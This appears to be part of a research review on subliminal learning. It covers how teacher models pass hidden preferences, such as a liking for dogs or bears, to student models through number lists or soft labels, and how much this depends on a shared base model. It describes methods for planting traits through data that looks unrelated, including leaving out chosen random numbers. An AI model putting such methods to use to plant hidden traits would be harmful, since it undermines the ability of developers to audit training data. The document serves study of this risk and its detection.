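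| Base models (dog preference only) | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 96% | 49.0 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 54% | 10.4 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 28% | 3.3 points |
| Both different | 14% | 5.6 points |

Shared starting weights still help. When Tang and colleagues compared students with the same settings, including those that failed, students with shared starting weights gained about 7 points more on average than those without. Sharing only the data order gave no clear advantage over sharing neither. Using the same model helped far more, beating even models with the same starting weights by 38 points on average.

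Here "starting weights" means the random values from before pretraining, so only the same-model rows meet the theorem's condition. Two networks pretrained from the same random values might still keep some hidden units in similar roles, which would make them respond more similarly to training. That would explain the intermediate result in Pythia, but Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

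Even trying to reproduce the same model can lose most of the advantage. Tang and colleagues pretrained Pythia-160M again with the original starting weights, data order and version of the training software, but on eight graphics processors instead of 32. Small numerical differences can build up over 143,000 steps. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same starting weights but different data orders.

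The OLMo results don't show the same benefit from shared starting weights. Students with the same starting weights as their teacher but a different corpus did no better than students that shared neither. Students that shared only the corpus did slightly better than both groups, but none of these differences is statistically significant. A shared corpus therefore seems to matter at least as much as shared starting weights in OLMo, but the experiment is too small to establish that it matters more. It included only three pairs of models that shared only the corpus, and it tested only a preference for elephants.

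The theorem can't apply to models of different sizes, yet the preference for dogs passed in both directions between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B. These models have similar tokenizers, so the results may not hold for models that split numbers into tokens very differently.

### Mislabelled models and long training

The row for different starting weights and the same data order was nearly based on the wrong models. PolyPythia includes three public models that supposedly differ from the original Pythia-160M only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that these weights differed at step 0 but were identical to the original model's by step 1, so all three models had trained from the same starting weights as the original.

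Unused rows in the models' input layer confirmed this. These rows correspond to no real token, so training gives them no gradient and only shrinks them slightly. In the finished models, they still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1. Tang and colleagues then pretrained the copy of the original and two new models with different starting weights. The corrected row depends on these three models, so it is less certain than it would seem from the number of students.

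The models retained one trace of their original random weights. The Adam optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and each model's averages appear to have still been based on weights it no longer had. By the end of pretraining, the three models were about as far from the original model as models trained with a different data order.

The gap between same-model and cross-model transfer also depends on when training stops. Same-model transfer in Pythia typically peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the number lists and then declined, while cross-model transfer was still rising on average when the experiment ended after 20 passes. Long training also made the Pythia students worse at predicting ordinary text, so their largest gains may not occur in practical distillation. This is less of a concern for OLMo, whose students lost very little of that ability.

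Even so, transfer was almost always stronger when teacher and student shared a base model. Tang and colleagues compared students from different base models trained on numbers generated by the same teachers. The student that shared the teacher's base model did best throughout training in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons. In the other two Pythia comparisons, students from a different base model overtook it late in training.

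### How one model's numbers can affect another

Transfer could occur without shared parameters, but it would usually be weaker. To see why, suppose a small training step that raises a model's logit for some number $v$ also changes its logit for "dog" after a question about its favourite animal. Let $c_v$ be the strength of this link. To first order, the link is the inner product of the two logits' gradients, so it is equally strong in both directions. A step that raises the logit for "dog" therefore changes the logit for $v$ in proportion to $c_v$.

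Now let a teacher take one such step to raise "dog", and let a student take one squared-error step to match the teacher's number logits. A control student trains to match the original teacher instead, so comparing the two students removes any difference that existed between the base models from the start. What remains is a change in the student's "dog" logit proportional to

$$\sum_v c_v^{S}\,c_v^{T}$$

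where $c_v^{S}$ is the link in the student's base model and $c_v^{T}$ is the link in the teacher's. If the base models are the same, this is a sum of squares and can't be negative. If they differ, the result depends on how similar their links are.

Suppose the teacher's links for three numbers are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. A student from the same base model gets a total of 0.14. A student with links of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 gets only 0.01, and one with links of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 gets −0.06, so its preference for dogs falls. On this account, weak but positive transfer means the two models' links are partly alike. The similarity might come from the text they both learned from, or from what remains of shared starting weights.

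Blank and colleagues found related evidence using steering vectors. For ten traits, they added a trait's vector to a model and measured how much better the steered model predicted text from a model with that trait. The improvement was most reliable when the text and the vector came from the same model, and weaker when they came from different models. They concluded that part of each vector's effect on unrelated text is specific to the model. With two versions of OLMo-3-7B, Instruct and Think, the vectors improved predictions in every combination. Closely related models therefore seem to share more of these effects, as the calculation would predict.

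### Numbers without a teacher

The links are easier to study when no teacher is involved. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers between 0 and 999. (Paulo also worked on Tang and colleagues' paper.) They first trained a student on all the numbers, then used the inner product of two gradients to estimate how much training on each number would push that student toward a particular animal. Finally, they trained a new student on the same lists but left some of the numbers out of its loss.

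Choosing which numbers to leave out had a large effect. Llama-3.2-1B initially named the elephant as its favourite animal in 17% of answers. Training raised the rate to 80% when the 27% of numbers that pushed most strongly against elephants were left out. Leaving out the numbers that pushed most strongly towards elephants reduced the rate to almost zero, while leaving out random numbers made little difference. The same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but hardly changed it for polar bears.

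These students had no teacher to move toward, so the preference must have come from their own links between numbers and animals. A teacher that writes certain numbers more often could influence a student through the same links. The effect also did not depend on just a few numbers. Long and Paulo divided the numbers into ten groups by estimated effect and left out one group at a time. The rate for elephants rose steadily from 1% when they left out the numbers most favourable to elephants to 50% when they left out the least favourable.

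Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers differ between models, even models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds or data orders. This helps explain why number lists lose much of their effect on a student from another base model. Models with different most effective numbers can still share some weaker links, so the finding is consistent with the successful transfers in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

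The links can also change while a single model trains. When Long and Paulo estimated them in the original Llama model instead of one already trained on random numbers, leaving out the numbers unfavourable to elephants raised the rate to only about 25–28%. Leaving out the favourable numbers still lowered it. The method works best with models that treat a multi-digit number as one token, and they describe their results as preliminary.

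### Why soft labels cross more easily

Tang and colleagues found that, with soft labels, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage in picking up its preferences. The teachers in these soft-label experiments learned to prefer an animal by training on synthetic documents that mentioned its popularity as background information. Control students learned from teachers trained on similar documents without animals. The researchers tested preferences for bears and lions across all 100 ordered teacher-student pairings of ten Pythia-160M base models, and every student had a stronger preference than its control.

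The preference for bears also passed between models of different sizes and families. Tang and colleagues tested Pythia models of different sizes, paired two of them with an OLMo model from the chip company AMD, and paired a small Qwen2.5 model with a small Qwen3 model. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, students gained at least 2 points on average, with a 95% interval above zero. In the other four pairs, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion parameters.

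In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student gained more from a teacher built on a different base model than from one built on its own. The advantage was about 30 points when the AMD model taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. A stronger preference in the teacher can't explain all 13 cases, because in five of them the teacher from the different model had a weaker preference for bears than the same-model teacher.

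These results are hard to explain by movement toward the teacher's parameters. They make more sense if the student learns from the probability of the word "bear" itself, which the teacher can raise even in text filtered to exclude bears.

In the earlier calculation, the tokens $v$ now include "bear" as well as unrelated words. Raising the probability of "bear" in ordinary prose will usually also raise it after a question about favourite animals, because the same output weights score the word in both contexts. This link is therefore likely to be positive in any trained language model, even if the links from unrelated words differ between models. A student doesn't need to resemble its teacher to learn this way, as long as both use the same token for "bear".

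Tang and colleagues trained students to match only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss. Some of the preference for bears still passed between copies of Pythia-160M, but almost none passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M therefore depended almost entirely on the animal names.

This makes the 26 successful pairs weaker evidence of subliminal learning in the original sense, because bears appeared in the training targets, though not in the text. However, the researchers reported the removal test between different models for only one pair, in one direction. The students in the 26 pairs also trained on nearly the full vocabulary instead of ten tokens, so the other tokens might have contributed more in some of them.

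The method also requires compatible tokenizers, because the student and teacher must assign probabilities to the same tokens. For models from different families, Tang and colleagues kept only the block of tokens on which both tokenizers agreed. It is unknown whether a preference would pass as easily between models with very different vocabularies. They also tested only narrow traits, mainly preferences for animals, with smaller tests of trees and colours.

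### Good teachers and good students

Swapping the teacher's and student's base models can greatly change how much of a preference passes. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. The size difference alone doesn't explain this, because transfer was about equal in both directions between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, whose sizes differ by about the same ratio as those of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

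Number lists produced similar differences between models of the same size. Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M with newer software that used a slightly different learning-rate schedule. This model passed a preference for dogs strongly to both the original and the other retrained copy, but received little from either. Among the OLMo models, the one trained on C4 was a relatively good teacher and the one trained on Dolma a relatively good student. These roles depend partly on the trait. The differences were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs.

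The one-step calculation doesn't predict such differences. Its sum stays the same if the teacher and student swap places, so with equal step sizes, transfer should be equal in both directions. Something outside the calculation must differ, such as how far fine-tuning moves each model or how its links change during training.

To separate teaching ability from learning ability, Tang and colleagues built teachers and students from different checkpoints of the same pretraining run. They used 13 checkpoints between steps 75,000 and 143,000 and trained students for every combination. Teachers fine-tuned from checkpoints early in pretraining already named the preferred animal almost every time, but passed little of the preference to students from the same checkpoint. Transfer rose sharply later in pretraining.

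That rise required both a better teacher and a better student. Teachers from step 85,000 passed more of a preference for dogs to students from later checkpoints than to students from their own. Students from step 85,000 acquired little from any teacher. A test that used only this checkpoint as teacher and student would have found weak transfer and missed the greater effect its numbers had on later students.

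Tang and colleagues described the whole grid with a simple formula:

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\,b_s + c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}$$

Here $M_{ts}$ is the average gain when checkpoint $t$ teaches checkpoint $s$. The factor $a_t$ is how effective $t$ is as a teacher, and $b_s$ is how responsive $s$ is as a student. The last term adds transfer between checkpoints that are close together in pretraining, where $c$ sets its size and $L$ sets how quickly it fades with distance.

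Suppose checkpoint A has a teaching factor of 0.9 and a learning factor of 0.3, and checkpoint B has factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Leaving out the last term, A passes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to B, while B passes only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to A. The last term is the same in both directions, so it can't cause the difference.

Across 13 Pythia grids, the product of the two factors explained 85–97% of the variation. Adding the term for closeness raised this to 95–98%. When the researchers fitted the formula to part of each grid and predicted the rest, it still explained 90–97%. It also worked well for three of four OLMo models. However, the formula doesn't explain what makes a checkpoint a good teacher or student.

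The closeness term is consistent with a student learning more from a teacher near its own parameters, but in most of the Pythia grids it explained much less of the variation than the two factors did. The theorem's guarantee about direction applies equally to same-checkpoint pairs early and late in pretraining, provided its other conditions hold. Yet the amount of transfer differs greatly between such pairs, so shared parameters alone can't explain how much a student learns.

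As transfer increased during pretraining in several Pythia models, the teachers' outputs became concentrated on fewer numbers. Among 11 finished models, transfer also tended to be stronger when the teacher's outputs were more concentrated, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.77. This fits the finding that number frequencies can carry part of a preference, but a correlation across 11 models doesn't show that concentration causes transfer.

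With soft labels, the teacher's ability to pass on a preference and the student's ability to learn it also develop separately, though much earlier. In all 33 grids that Tang and colleagues tested, teachers from step 2,000 passed a preference for bears to students from later checkpoints. Later teachers had stronger preferences but passed almost none of them to students from step 2,000. The student's ability to learn the preference appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

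A smaller experiment by another researcher found a similar pattern in five Pythia-410M models with different random seeds. Each model taught all five, giving a five-by-five grid of results. The trait was a tendency to write about entertainment, and the teachers passed it on by choosing between pairs of ordinary answers. Transfer was not noticeably stronger when teacher and student had the same seed, which suggests that a shared base model was not decisive. Two of the five models seemed able to teach and learn the trait, and one of them was a better teacher for every student. With only one trait and five models, this is weak support for the same distinction, and the ordinary answers may have carried some meaning.

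Some failures blamed on a difference between base models may instead occur because the student responds weakly to the training. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), teachers prompted to prefer an animal wrote lists of numbers. A method called SALVE could approximately recover the prompt from these lists, even when students trained on them hardly changed. Two Llama-3 models were among these students, even at the learning rate that affected them most.

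One of the two was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which acquired so little of the Qwen teacher's preference for cats. The change of model family may therefore explain less of the wide gap between the Qwen and Llama students than it first appears to. One way to check would be to train the same Llama model on a million lists from a Llama teacher with the same preference. If it still named the cat in only a few percent of answers, its weak response to the Qwen teacher would be poor evidence about whether a teacher and student need to share a base.
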